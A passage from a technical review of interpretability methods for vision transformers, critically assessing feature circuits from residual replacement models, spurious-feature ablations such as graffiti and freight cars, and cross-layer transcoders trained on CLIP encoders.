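| Features, naive | 64.9 / 58.9 / 50.7 | 46.9 / 42.2 / 40.3 | 94.2 / 99.0 / 99.3 |
| + edge-based selection | 74.2 / 64.1 / 52.2 | 48.6 / 43.4 / 43.0 | 93.4 / 98.8 / 99.2 |
| + gradient correction | 94.1 / 85.1 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 / 99.7 |
| Neurons, random | 24.9 / 24.7 / 25.0 | – | 81.0 / 82.6 / 87.7 |
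| Neurons, naive | 23.0 / 25.8 / 29.2 | – | 95.2 / 94.9 / 97.1 |
| + edge-based selection | 26.3 / 26.7 / 30.2 | – | 92.4 / 93.7 / 97.1 |
| + gradient correction | 61.4 / 42.8 / 32.4 | – | 94.2 / 94.4 / 95.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the gradients. In the supervised ViT, edge-based selection adds 9.3 points of faithfulness to feature circuits, and the correction adds another 19.9. In CLIP, the gains are 1.5 and 30.1. The correction was only added after edge-based selection, so the table doesn't show how node-based selection would perform with corrected gradients. Still, ordinary gradients seem to have limited faithfulness much more than the choice of selection method did.

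This may also explain part of why edge attribution patching, which also relies on ordinary gradients, did little better than random selection in the earlier tests on edges between heads and MLPs. Averaging the gradient over several inputs, as EAP-IG does, may not be the best remedy. In heatmap tests by Mehri and colleagues, the simplest gradient method scored 30.7 on average across seven models, and their correction raised its score to 45.1. Integrated gradients, the method behind EAP-IG, scored only 32.1. The edge experiments are worth repeating with corrected gradients to see whether they can compete with the much slower search that tests one edge at a time.

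### Features against neurons

Feature circuits are 33 to 50 points more faithful than neuron circuits with corrected gradients. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that SAEs separate the neurons' mixed contents into more compact units. Marks and colleagues found a similar gap in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on tasks that require choosing a singular or plural verb. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

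But the comparison is not entirely fair, because feature circuits can include an error term and neuron circuits have no equivalent. The error term counts as one node, although it may hold up to 15% of the variance here. Marks and colleagues warn that error terms can't be fairly compared with neurons for this reason, so they also tested feature circuits without them. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. The same could happen with the residual replacement model, which is built entirely on the residual stream. The table doesn't show how much of the 94.1% depends on error terms, and the most useful addition would be a result without them.

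The neurons are also a fairly weak baseline, because here they are only the coordinates of the residual stream. The MLPs' hidden neurons would be a stronger baseline, because each passes through its own non-linearity.

Evidence from language models is mixed. On the *MIB* benchmark's task of finding where a model represents a given variable, SAE features did no better than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small, and its method also blocks some gradients in the backward pass. The vision results partly agree. Correcting the gradients raised neuron circuits in the supervised ViT from 26.3% to 61.4%, a larger gain than for features, but the same correction gained only 2.2 points in CLIP.

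### How demanding the tests are

The high completeness scores are less impressive than they look because random feature circuits already reach 78 to 90%, mostly due to the emphasis on large circuits. If removing a random 10% of the features did no harm and removing 20% destroyed the prediction, random circuits would score 85%. A score of 99.6% is better than chance, but no score can be much better. In all three models, edge-based selection slightly lowered the completeness scores of feature circuits while raising their faithfulness, as in the lemon example.

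The final circuits score about 54% on causality, compared with 31 to 36% for random ones. The earlier nodes of a circuit clearly influence the later ones, but the test doesn't measure whether any of them matter for the prediction. Kim and colleagues show this by comparing their circuits with those from cross-layer attribution, a method that Rajaram and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. It selects features for their influence on later layers, regardless of their effect on the output. In the supervised ViT, its circuits score slightly higher on causality, at 57.2%, but reach only 56.3% on faithfulness. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its published description because no code was available, so the comparison may understate its performance.

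None of the three tests checks individual edges. The search produces a set of nodes, and all three tests ablate nodes and leave the connections among the others in place. A circuit could therefore score well on all three even if an edge between two features were wrong. Checking one edge would take two extra runs. The first would set the upstream feature to its median and record the downstream feature's new value. The second would leave the upstream feature unchanged, set the downstream feature to the recorded value, and measure the change in the class score. This is path patching, and it would take fairly little compute for a circuit with three features per layer.

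The scores are also weak evidence of how faithful circuits of that size are, and those are the circuits people read. Three features out of 3,072 are 0.1% of a layer, and circuits that small contribute almost nothing to the area under the curve. Kim and colleagues don't report a separate faithfulness score for these circuits, and it could be far below 94.1%. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labeled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Small circuits may still include the most important features, but they may not account for most of a prediction.

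### The price of a readable graph

Averaging over tokens removes the layout of the image. An ear above a muzzle and an ear below it give the same averages for "ear" and "muzzle", and the graph can show the difference only if some other feature represents the arrangement. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel. If "yellow" raises the lemon score in the patches on the fruit and lowers it by the same amount in the patches on the tablecloth, the edge has zero importance.

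Kim and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that many tokens, especially neighbouring patches, represent similar features, so most of their interactions add little information. They concede that some interactions, such as those involving the [CLS] token, may still be important. A feature has the same node whether it fires on the [CLS] token or on a patch. A circuit can therefore show that "citrus" in one layer supports "lemon" in the next without showing when the information reached the [CLS] token, which is used for classification. They leave this question to future work.

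Leaving out the attention and MLP blocks has a similar drawback. An edge from "oval" to "citrus" in a circuit would look the same whether an attention head had collected parts of the outline from several patches or an MLP had combined shape and texture within a single patch. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures the roles of these blocks only indirectly, through gradients, and doesn't explain what they do.

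Each circuit also describes only one image. Kim and colleagues note that averaging the circuits of all images in a class might not give a meaningful result, because the model may, for example, recognise different lemons in different ways. Visual Circuit Discovery, by contrast, produces one circuit for a whole class and tests each of its edges.

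## What the paths traced through the residual stream show

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues present about twenty circuits small enough to read, typically with three features in each of 11 layers. Tracing a path through such a circuit is worthwhile if it explains more than a list of the features active at each layer.

### From green to Granny Smith

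For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the supervised ViT-B/16's circuit consists mainly of features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5. Round-shape features appear by layer 6, and by layer 8 these have become features for round fruit. A feature in layer 9 fires only for Granny Smiths. It continues to the end of the circuit, where it dominates the prediction.

A list of active features would show much the same progression, but the path also includes edges, which help distinguish the steps where the network forms something new from those where it carries existing content forward. Kim and colleagues compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers. In seven of the ten steps from layer 0 to layer 10, the strongest edges connect the features whose directions are most alike, as one would expect if the residual connection were passing the same content along. The exceptions are the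 steps from layer 0 to 1, 3 to 4 and 8 to 9.

The step from layer 8 to layer 9 matters most, because colour and shape are supposed to combine there into a representation of an apple. But the error term also appears to contribute a lot at this step, so some of what produces the Granny Smith feature has no label.

Two features in layer 3 have edges of similar strength to L4#58, a feature in layer 4. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with it, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the two features jointly build L4#58. The edge strengths support that reading, but the rise to 0.62 adds little evidence, because the sum of any two perpendicular directions with those similarities would have a similarity of about 0.65, and another feature in layer 3 reaches 0.68 by itself.

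The circuit also doesn't explain where the roundness comes from, since the colour green alone can't produce a detector for round shapes. The outline might come from how the green patches are arranged, which the graph averages away, or from features outside the top three. A simple test of the proposed path would be to recolour the apple red, which should weaken the Granny Smith feature while the round-fruit features stay active.

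The edges are more informative in other circuits. In a photograph of a street sign, the lettering first activates a feature for stripes in layer 0, then one for diagonal lines and one for curves, and from layer 3 onwards features for letters and numerals. The path connects the stripe feature to the text, whereas in a list of features it would look unrelated to the sign.

In a photograph of a tabby cat, layer 8 features for whiskers and a cat's eye contribute to a cat-face feature in layer 9. The face feature, along with features for stripes and fur, supports a tabby feature in layer 10. Of these, only the stripes help distinguish a tabby from most other cats. The search traces the tabby logit relative to the average of all 1,000 classes, so it favours any feature that suggests a cat. Explaining why the model predicted "tabby" over "Persian cat" would require tracing the difference between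 those two logits.

### Curves in two kinds of network

The same search can explain why a feature fires if its target is the feature's activation instead of the class logit. Kim and colleagues did this for L3#801, which detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 lead to a line detector in layer 1 (L1#299), and line detectors lead to a curve detector in layer 2 (L2#579). Curve and line detectors then combine into L3#801. In DINOv2 and CLIP, lines at different angles also lead to curve detectors.

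The sequence closely resembles one in InceptionV1, a convolutional network whose early layers researchers have studied neuron by neuron. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes curve neurons in four consecutive layers of that network, where simpler ones help build more selective ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the two architectures may process images in similar ways.

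The evidence for the InceptionV1 circuit is much stronger. For *Curve Detectors*, the researchers drew artificial curves with different angles, curvatures and colours. One of them also sorted more than 800 images by hand, covering the whole range of one neuron's activations. The input to each of these neurons is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each activation's exact contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights and used it to build a network by hand. The hand-built curve neurons responded much like the real ones across a range of angles and radii.

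No comparable test supports the path in the vision transformer. The averaged graph contains only the line detectors, whereas a convolutional network's weights also specify where each line should be relative to the others, which distinguishes a curve from a bundle of unconnected lines. The path also doesn't show whether attention was involved, since an MLP could detect a curve that fits within one patch.

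An ablation could still show that the path provides information that a list of active features does not. If L1#299 helps to build the curve detector L3#801, switching L1#299 off should weaken the detector's response to some angles more than to others, an effect that no one could predict from the list alone.

### The left side of an object

L3#509 fires on the left side of an object. Its circuit begins with sharply localised position detectors in layer 0 (L0#80 and L0#169), which combine into a broader one in layer 1 (L1#239). This broader detector and other nodes, including the layer 2 error term, contribute to L3#509.

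This path shows that L3#509 depends on position detectors, which its label doesn't suggest. Position detectors respond to fixed places in the image, but the left side of an object moves with the object. If L3#509 relies heavily on fixed positions, it may partly be a detector for the left side of the image, which would look the same as a detector for the left side of an object in photographs where the object is centred. Alternatively, the other nodes or the error term may indicate where the object is. Moving the same object across a plain background would help distinguish these explanations.

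SAE error terms are hard to interpret. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that members of an AI Safety Camp project, prompted by work on language models, trained linear probes on the error terms and got inconclusive results.

In one CLIP circuit, a detector for the bottom of the image (L3#1515) and an object detector (L3#419) combine into a feature for the background at the bottom (L4#70). This circuit gives a fuller explanation of how the feature might work because it contains information about both position and object.

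### Labels that fit too easily

The explanations of these circuits are all unsurprising. Kim and colleagues introduce their apple example by noting that one might expect the model to detect green and round first, and then report that it does. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that it is easy to imagine how a network builds curve detectors from edge detectors. An expected result can be correct, but readers are less likely to notice a wrong connection in a circuit if the explanation already makes sense to them.

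Labels can be wrong for the same reason. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve neurons show clocks, and *Curve Detectors* warns that this could lead someone to call it a clock detector. That mistake would be hard to notice in a circuit for "wall clock", where a clock detector would seem to belong.

People can also describe the same feature differently depending on the photograph being explained. In DINOv2's circuit for a goose, L3#1268 represents the left side of the bird's eye. In the circuit for a hare, it is one of several features that represent the eye as a texture or a distinct shape. Both circuits continue to the same two animal-eye features, L4#316 and L5#1225. Because the search traced the two images separately, this recurrence is better evidence for the path than either description alone.

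Kim and colleagues describe the street-sign circuit as ending with features for signal lights and a prediction of "traffic light", which is odd because that is a separate ImageNet class. If this isn't a slip in the description, it would be useful to know whether the lights caused the model to misclassify the image.

A blind test could measure how easily people find a story in these graphs. Researchers could mix real circuits with decoys that contain the same features but have shuffled edges, then ask readers which ones make sense. If readers found the decoys equally convincing, most of the appeal would come from the features' labels rather than the edges.

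### Images of the same class

To see how much paths vary from image to image, Kim and colleagues compared larger circuits, with 100 features per layer, using the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features in two circuits at the same layer. The researchers subtracted the score expected for random sets. In a layer with 3,072 features, two random sets of 100 share about three, so two circuits of 100 features with 43 in common would have an adjusted score of about 0.40.

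In all three models, circuits for two images of the same class became more alike in the later layers, while circuits for images of different classes still had little in common. This suggests that a model starts with the colours and lines in each photograph and gradually arrives at features shared by the whole class.

Some of this convergence may come from the search itself. Searches for two circuits of the same class start from the same logit, so both tend to select late features that raise it, whereas searches for different classes start from different logits. A fairer comparison would also trace the same logit on images of different classes. Comparing the features active in each layer without tracing would help too, because these might converge just as much.

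### Graffiti and the freight car

The freight car is the best example of a circuit revealing something a user of the model would want to change. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and many classifiers have learned to associate the two. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object is absent. They found pictures of graffiti without a freight car that four networks all classified as "freight car". They also found bees on a bird feeder classified as "hummingbird", even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

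In the supervised ViT's circuit for one photograph, the freight-car feature in layer 10 (L10#1534) has three inputs from layer 9: graffiti (L9#2371), container (L9#2729) and wheel (L9#553). The edge from the graffiti feature suggests that the model uses graffiti to recognise freight cars, alongside two actual parts of the object. A list of active features wouldn't show this connection.

Even without tracing a path, ranking all the layer 9 features by their estimated effect on the freight-car logit would distinguish a feature that matters from one that is merely active. Tracing the path also shows that the effect passes through L10#1534, only one layer later. The earlier layers of the circuit play no part in the diagnosis.

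### Removing one feature per class

Kim and colleagues tested the diagnosis by ablation. They chose seven classes known to have spurious features and traced a circuit for one image of each. In each circuit, they picked one spurious feature from layer 9 by hand and switched it off. Besides graffiti, they removed features for bird feeders (hummingbird), eucalyptus (koala), water jets (fireboat), labels (hard disc), houses and rivers (gondola), and tennis courts or players (racket).

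They measured the result on a dataset that Neuhaus and colleagues built for this purpose, with 75 images per class that show the spurious feature without the object. The score is an AUC, the probability that the model gives a random photograph of the real object a higher class probability than a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. Suppose the model's probabilities for the class "freight car" are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three photographs of freight cars, and 0.6 and 0.2 on two photographs of walls with graffiti. The freight car scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. If removing the graffiti feature lowers the first wall to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the AUC rises to 1.

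| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix is the repair method that Neuhaus and colleagues developed. It breaks a class's logit into components that capture how the training images of that class vary, and people mark the spurious ones. SpuFix then removes the positive contributions of those components:

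$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

where $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of component $l$ to it, and $S_k$ is the set of spurious components. The researchers found the components in a ResNet-50. To apply the method to another network, they use all the training images of the class to find the matching directions in that network's penultimate layer.

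Removing one feature found in one image achieved 79% of SpuFix's improvement, which suggests that the feature matters throughout the class, as the convergence in later layers would predict. Kim and colleagues call SpuFix an upper bound, but a model that didn't rely on the spurious features at all should score close to 1. Their edit closed about a third of the gap between the original model's score and 1.

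The seven classes may be unusually easy to repair. Across 100 classes, SpuFix raised the mean AUC of two ViT-B models by less than 0.01, compared with 0.063 on these seven. The comparison is rough because the model weights may differ. The seven also don't include flagpole or bookshop, which Neuhaus and colleagues single out as difficult.

Accuracy on the seven classes could also have fallen much more than overall accuracy. Only 350 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set belong to these classes. A drop of 0.001 in overall accuracy is about 50 images, and if all of them were in the seven classes, accuracy there would have fallen by about 14 percentage points. Separate accuracy figures for each class would show whether this happened.

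Kim and colleagues also knew beforehand which classes had a problem and what it was, and they chose images that contained the spurious feature. Finding graffiti therefore shows that the circuit includes the known problem, but not that someone inspecting the circuit without that knowledge would have discovered it. A harder test would mix affected classes with unaffected ones and count false alarms as well as hits.

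A method that studies one layer at a time could probably have produced the same benefit. The edit changes one feature in one layer, and SpuFix does slightly better without tracing any path. Kim and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, which is to rank the features of layer 9 by their effect on the class logit, let a person pick the spurious one from the top of the list, and remove it.

Blocking only the influence of L9#2371 on L10#1534 would be a more selective edit, because the model could still use graffiti for classes where it might be relevant. If graffiti still raised the freight-car logit after this edit, its effect must also travel by another path, which tracing the circuit again could reveal.

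## Replacing feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders

The residual replacement model traces a feature such as graffiti from layer to layer but doesn't show what the MLPs compute along the way. A transcoder is a small sparse network that replaces an MLP so that researchers can read the computation from the transcoder's features.

### Describing an output or predicting it

Suppose an MLP responds to yellow and feathers in a patch token by writing $2\cdot\max(0,\ \text{yellow}+\text{feathers}-3)$ in a "goldfinch" direction. If a patch has yellow at 3 and feathers at 2, the MLP writes 4. An SAE trained on the MLP's output would correctly describe this as "goldfinch, strength 4", but the description would be the same if the MLP had written 4 in response to a beak.

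A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. Its goldfinch feature needs an encoder vector that reads yellow and feathers and a decoder vector that writes "goldfinch". Because the feature includes the condition for firing, it also predicts that the MLP will write nothing for a patch with yellow at 1 and feathers at 1.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with the loss

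$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction and $z$ holds its feature activations. The second term keeps most features inactive. An SAE's loss has the same form, but its target is the SAE's own input. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted an account of the MLP that holds for every input. With SAE features on either side of an MLP, the strength of the connection between two features changes from input to input, because the MLP is non-linear. A transcoder's weights stay the same.

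Most comparisons find transcoders little or no worse than SAEs, although predicting an output seems harder than copying it. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders did as well as SAEs or modestly better in all six configurations tested on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. However, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the developers of Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

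### Building a cross-layer transcoder

A standard transcoder predicts the MLP output of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this design for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), so that a single feature could represent content that would otherwise need a near-duplicate at every layer. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues adapted it to CLIP's image encoders in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026).

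At each layer $i$, the encoder reads $x_{i,t}$, the normalised vector that token $t$'s MLP receives, and computes

$$z_{i,t} = \phi(x_{i,t}E_i)$$

where the matrix $E_i$ gives every feature a score and $\phi$ decides which scores to keep. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried three rules. JumpReLU keeps every score above a threshold that it learns separately for each feature. ReLU-Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest positive scores. Abs-Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ scores that are furthest from zero, with their signs.

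If four features have scores of 3, −4, 1 and 0.5, JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.4 keeps 3, 1 and 0.5. With $k=2$, ReLU-Top-$k$ keeps 3 and 1, while Abs-Top-$k$ keeps 3 and −4. A feature that can be negative may be harder to label, because its positive and negative values can represent different things.

The decoder then predicts the MLP output of layer $j$ from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

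$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$$

A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices, one for each pairing of a source layer with itself or a later layer. Each layer has 12,288 features, 16 for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The encoders and decoders together have about 850 million weights, 15 times as many as the MLPs they replace. The CLT processes each token separately, so the original attention blocks still carry all information between patches.

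Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity term:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_\ell \mathcal R(z_\ell)$$

The two Top-$k$ rules need no sparsity term because $k$ is fixed, here at 128. For JumpReLU, the penalty $\mathcal R$ is the average over features of $\tanh(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,|z|)$, where $c$ is a constant and $W$ concatenates a feature's decoder vectors, one for each target layer. The factor $\lVert W\rVert$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and scaling up its decoder vectors to compensate.

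This way of counting penalizes one feature that writes to many layers less than separate features that each write to one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 12 layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, whereas 12 separate features with one target each would have a total length of 12. A Top-$k$ rule adds no penalty for extra targets. Both methods therefore favor CLTs that rely on early features, regardless of which layers the network itself uses.

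### Fidelity at each layer

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a separate CLT for each combination of sparsity rule, image encoder (ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16) and dataset (CIFAR-100, COCO or ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet). They measured $R^2$, the share of variance in the MLP outputs that the CLT reproduces. Averaged over layers, it was mostly between 0.89 and 0.95, although Abs-Top-$k$ reached only 0.85 for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100. They say they evaluated on "the same test splits used for training CLTs". They probably meant test splits of the same datasets, but if the CLTs were trained on the test images, the results would be too favourable.

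ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, gave better results than ViT-B/32 in nearly every comparison. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that each smaller patch contains less information and is therefore easier to reproduce. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, ReLU-Top-$k$ had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 in the first and last layers, but only about 0.86 in layers 7 to 9, counting from 0. The other two rules fell to between 0.80 and 0.84 in those middle layers.

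Middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct in language models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. With ten active features per layer, the unexplained variance was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. They then let all layers share a total of 360 active features per token. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. This lowered the average unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1%. Some early layers also received more features than their low error seemed to justify, which Zhuo and colleagues connect with the ease of writing to later layers.

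*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports that CLTs for two other language models explain about 70 to 80% of the variance. The higher figures for vision don't show that images are easier for CLTs to model, because the Top-$k$ CLTs for CLIP use 128 active features per layer. To predict the last layer, they can combine 12 · 128 = 1,536 features, which is half the number of neurons in the MLP.

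### When the replaced layers feed one another

For these reconstruction scores, the CLT read the original network's activations at every layer. Cascaded replacement is a harder test, in which the CLT's predictions replace the MLP outputs in the residual stream. The next attention block and the next encoder then read the altered stream, so later predictions depend on earlier ones.

Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced every layer from a chosen starting point to layer 11, the last. They did this at the [CLS] token, at the patch tokens, or at all tokens. These are the resulting classification accuracies for ReLU-Top-$k$, in percent:

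| Encoder and dataset | Original | [CLS] only, all layers | All tokens, layers 7–11 | All tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| ViT-B/32, COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 65.56 | 58.82 |
| ViT-B/16, COCO | 43.56 | 43.62 | 43.58 | 42.08 |
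| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 84.32 | 80.94 |

Accuracy hardly changes when transcoders replace all the MLPs at the [CLS] token, or the last five MLPs at every token. Replacing every MLP at every token lowers ViT-B/32's accuracy by 10.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on ImageNet-100. Nearly all of this loss comes from the patch tokens, since replacing the MLPs only there gives accuracies of 51.12% and 68.74%. The loss also depends on the sparsity rule. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100, full replacement lowers accuracy by 1.2 points with JumpReLU and 13.6 with Abs-Top-$k$. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report how many features JumpReLU left active, so it may have done better simply by using more of them.

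Predictions can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. In a further test of ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, replacing all layers at the [CLS] token changed accuracy by only 0.07 points but flipped 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing layers 7 to 11 at the patch tokens flipped 15.0%, and accuracy again changed little. The replacement corrected about as many predictions as it made wrong. A flipped prediction is a failure for anyone who wants to explain why the network classified a particular image as it did, even if the new answer is right.

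### How errors compound

An $R^2$ of 0.91 sounds close to perfect, but it is based on squared lengths. If 9% of the variance is missing, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.09}$, or 30%, as long as the output's typical distance from its average. Each replaced layer adds an error of this kind to the stream, where it stays unless a later block cancels it. To a first approximation, the total deviation $e$ from the original stream grows as

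$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,e_\ell + r_\ell$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the new error at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ describes how that layer's attention block and replaced MLP respond to the deviation they receive.

Suppose every layer adds one unit of error. If the errors point in unrelated directions and later blocks leave them unchanged, the deviation after 12 layers is about $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.5 units. If they all point the same way and each layer also amplifies the existing deviation by 10%, it is 21.4 units. Each layer adds the same amount of error in both cases, so per-layer scores would not distinguish them.

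The CLT was trained only on streams from the intact network, and a disturbed stream may be unlike any of them. A small disturbance can also change which 128 features a Top-$k$ rule keeps, which makes the output jump. A wrong feature at layer 0 also directly affects the CLT's predictions for all 12 layers, so the errors in those predictions may point in related directions. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts, and they note that reconstruction errors can compound across layers.

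A layer's own $R^2$ is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls when the CLT replaces it. In ViT-B/32, layers 7 to 9 have the lowest $R^2$ on CIFAR-100, yet replacing layers 7 to 11 at all tokens leaves accuracy slightly above the original. Starting the replacement at layer 3 instead of 7 lowers accuracy by 7.2 points, and starting at layer 0 lowers it by another 3.7, even though the CLT reproduces the very first layers almost perfectly. Patch-token errors reach the [CLS] token through attention in later layers, so errors from early layers have more chances to spread, and those from layer 11 have none.

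$R^2$ also weights each direction by its variance rather than by its effect on the prediction. The unexplained 9% of the variance could be harmless, as a larger unexplained share was for one of the SAEs in *Prisma*, or it could contain the detail needed to tell two kinds of fish apart.

Training the CLT on its own disturbed streams might help. Optimising how the whole replacement behaves might also help, but Draye and colleagues found training unstable and noisy when they directly optimised one measure of this, the share of influence on the output that passes through features instead of error terms.

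### An easy test at the [CLS] token

When the CLT replaces only the [CLS] token's MLP outputs in ViT-B/32, the other 49 tokens still go through their original MLPs, and every attention block can move new information from them to the [CLS] token. Errors in the CLT's outputs can therefore do little to degrade the model's output.

Chatzoudis and colleagues have no control that replaces the MLP outputs at the [CLS] token with zeros or with their averages, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the model would lose without those outputs. The loss may be small, since CLIP lost little accuracy when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages. Their test left out indirect effects, so removing the outputs in a running network could reduce accuracy more. But if a constant vector works nearly as well as the MLP outputs, matching the original accuracy is weak evidence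 that the CLT has captured what the MLPs compute at this token.

### Dividing the credit among layers

Because the CLT's prediction is a sum, Chatzoudis and colleagues could ask how much of it each source layer supplies. Let $c_{i\to j} = z_iW_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$ be the contribution from source layer $i$ to target layer $j$. For each token, the projection score is

$$\frac{\langle c_{i\to j},\ \hat y_j\rangle}{\lVert\hat y_j\rVert_2^2}$$

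The score, averaged over tokens and images, measures how far a contribution extends in the direction of the full prediction, as a fraction of the prediction's length, so the scores for one target layer always add up to 1.

Suppose layer 2's prediction is the sum of (3, 0) from layer 1 and (−1, 1) from layer 2. The sum is (2, 1), and its squared length is 5. Layer 1's score is (3 · 2 + 0 · 1)/5 = 1.2, and layer 2's is (−1 · 2 + 1 · 1)/5 = −0.2. The negative score means that layer 2's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the combined prediction.

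The score measures how much each layer contributes to the vector, not to the class, so layer 2 can matter for the class even if its score is low. If the goldfinch logit depends only on the second number, layer 2 supplies all of the evidence for "goldfinch".

For patch tokens, most of the credit for each layer's output went to that layer's own features, with a little going to neighbouring layers and layer 0. For the [CLS] token, the credit was spread over many layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the final layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that patches mainly depend on computation within each layer, while the [CLS] token gathers meaning from the whole depth of the network. They suggest this may also explain why [CLS]-only replacement works, since no single layer's error matters much.

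The two kinds of token clearly differ, but the difference may have a less interesting cause. The [CLS] token starts out the same for every image, so much of what the MLPs write to it could also be the same. The CLT's equations have no constant term, so features have to supply this common part, and features from early layers can do so easily. They would then get high scores without carrying any information about the image. The early [CLS] token also can't contain information that attention only brings to it in later layers.

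In one example from Chatzoudis and colleagues, early [CLS] features do carry some information. When they used the features of a surfing photograph to search for similar training images, early-layer features retrieved images with similar colours and layouts, and last-layer features retrieved images of other surfers. To check how much of the credit reflects such differences between images, one could subtract each contribution's average over the dataset before computing the scores.

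### Dropping one layer and keeping four

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the scores by ablation at the last layer of ViT-B/32. For each image, they either dropped the highest-scoring source layer or kept only the four highest-scoring ones, then replaced the last MLP's output with the resulting vector. The table shows their results for all tokens. The figures in brackets are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the class probabilities move from the original ones (0 means no change).

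| Dataset | Original | All 12 sources | Top source dropped | Only top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.31% (0.010) | 59.68% (0.080) | 59.96% (0.071) |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.26% (0.010) | 42.98% (0.162) | 43.02% (0.016) |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.54% (0.007) | 74.94% (0.232) | 80.56% (0.011) |

The project page describes the top layers as "necessary and sufficient". ImageNet-100 fits that description well, because dropping the top source lowers accuracy by 5.6 points and keeping only the best four doesn't lower it. On CIFAR-100, keeping four sources does little better than dropping the top one in either accuracy or divergence, so four layers aren't sufficient there. On COCO, accuracy hardly changes in either condition, but the divergences support the claim, since dropping the top source changes the probabilities about ten times as much as keeping only four.

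Two controls would make these results easier to interpret. The first is to drop a random or low-ranked source. Without that comparison, the 5.6 points show that the top source matters, but not that it matters more than the others. The second is to remove all of the last MLP's output. In the two-source example, this leaves an error of 2.2, the length of the vector (2, 1), whereas dropping only the top source leaves an error of 3 because the remaining vector points the wrong way. Part of the damage from dropping a source could therefore come from unbalancing the sum.

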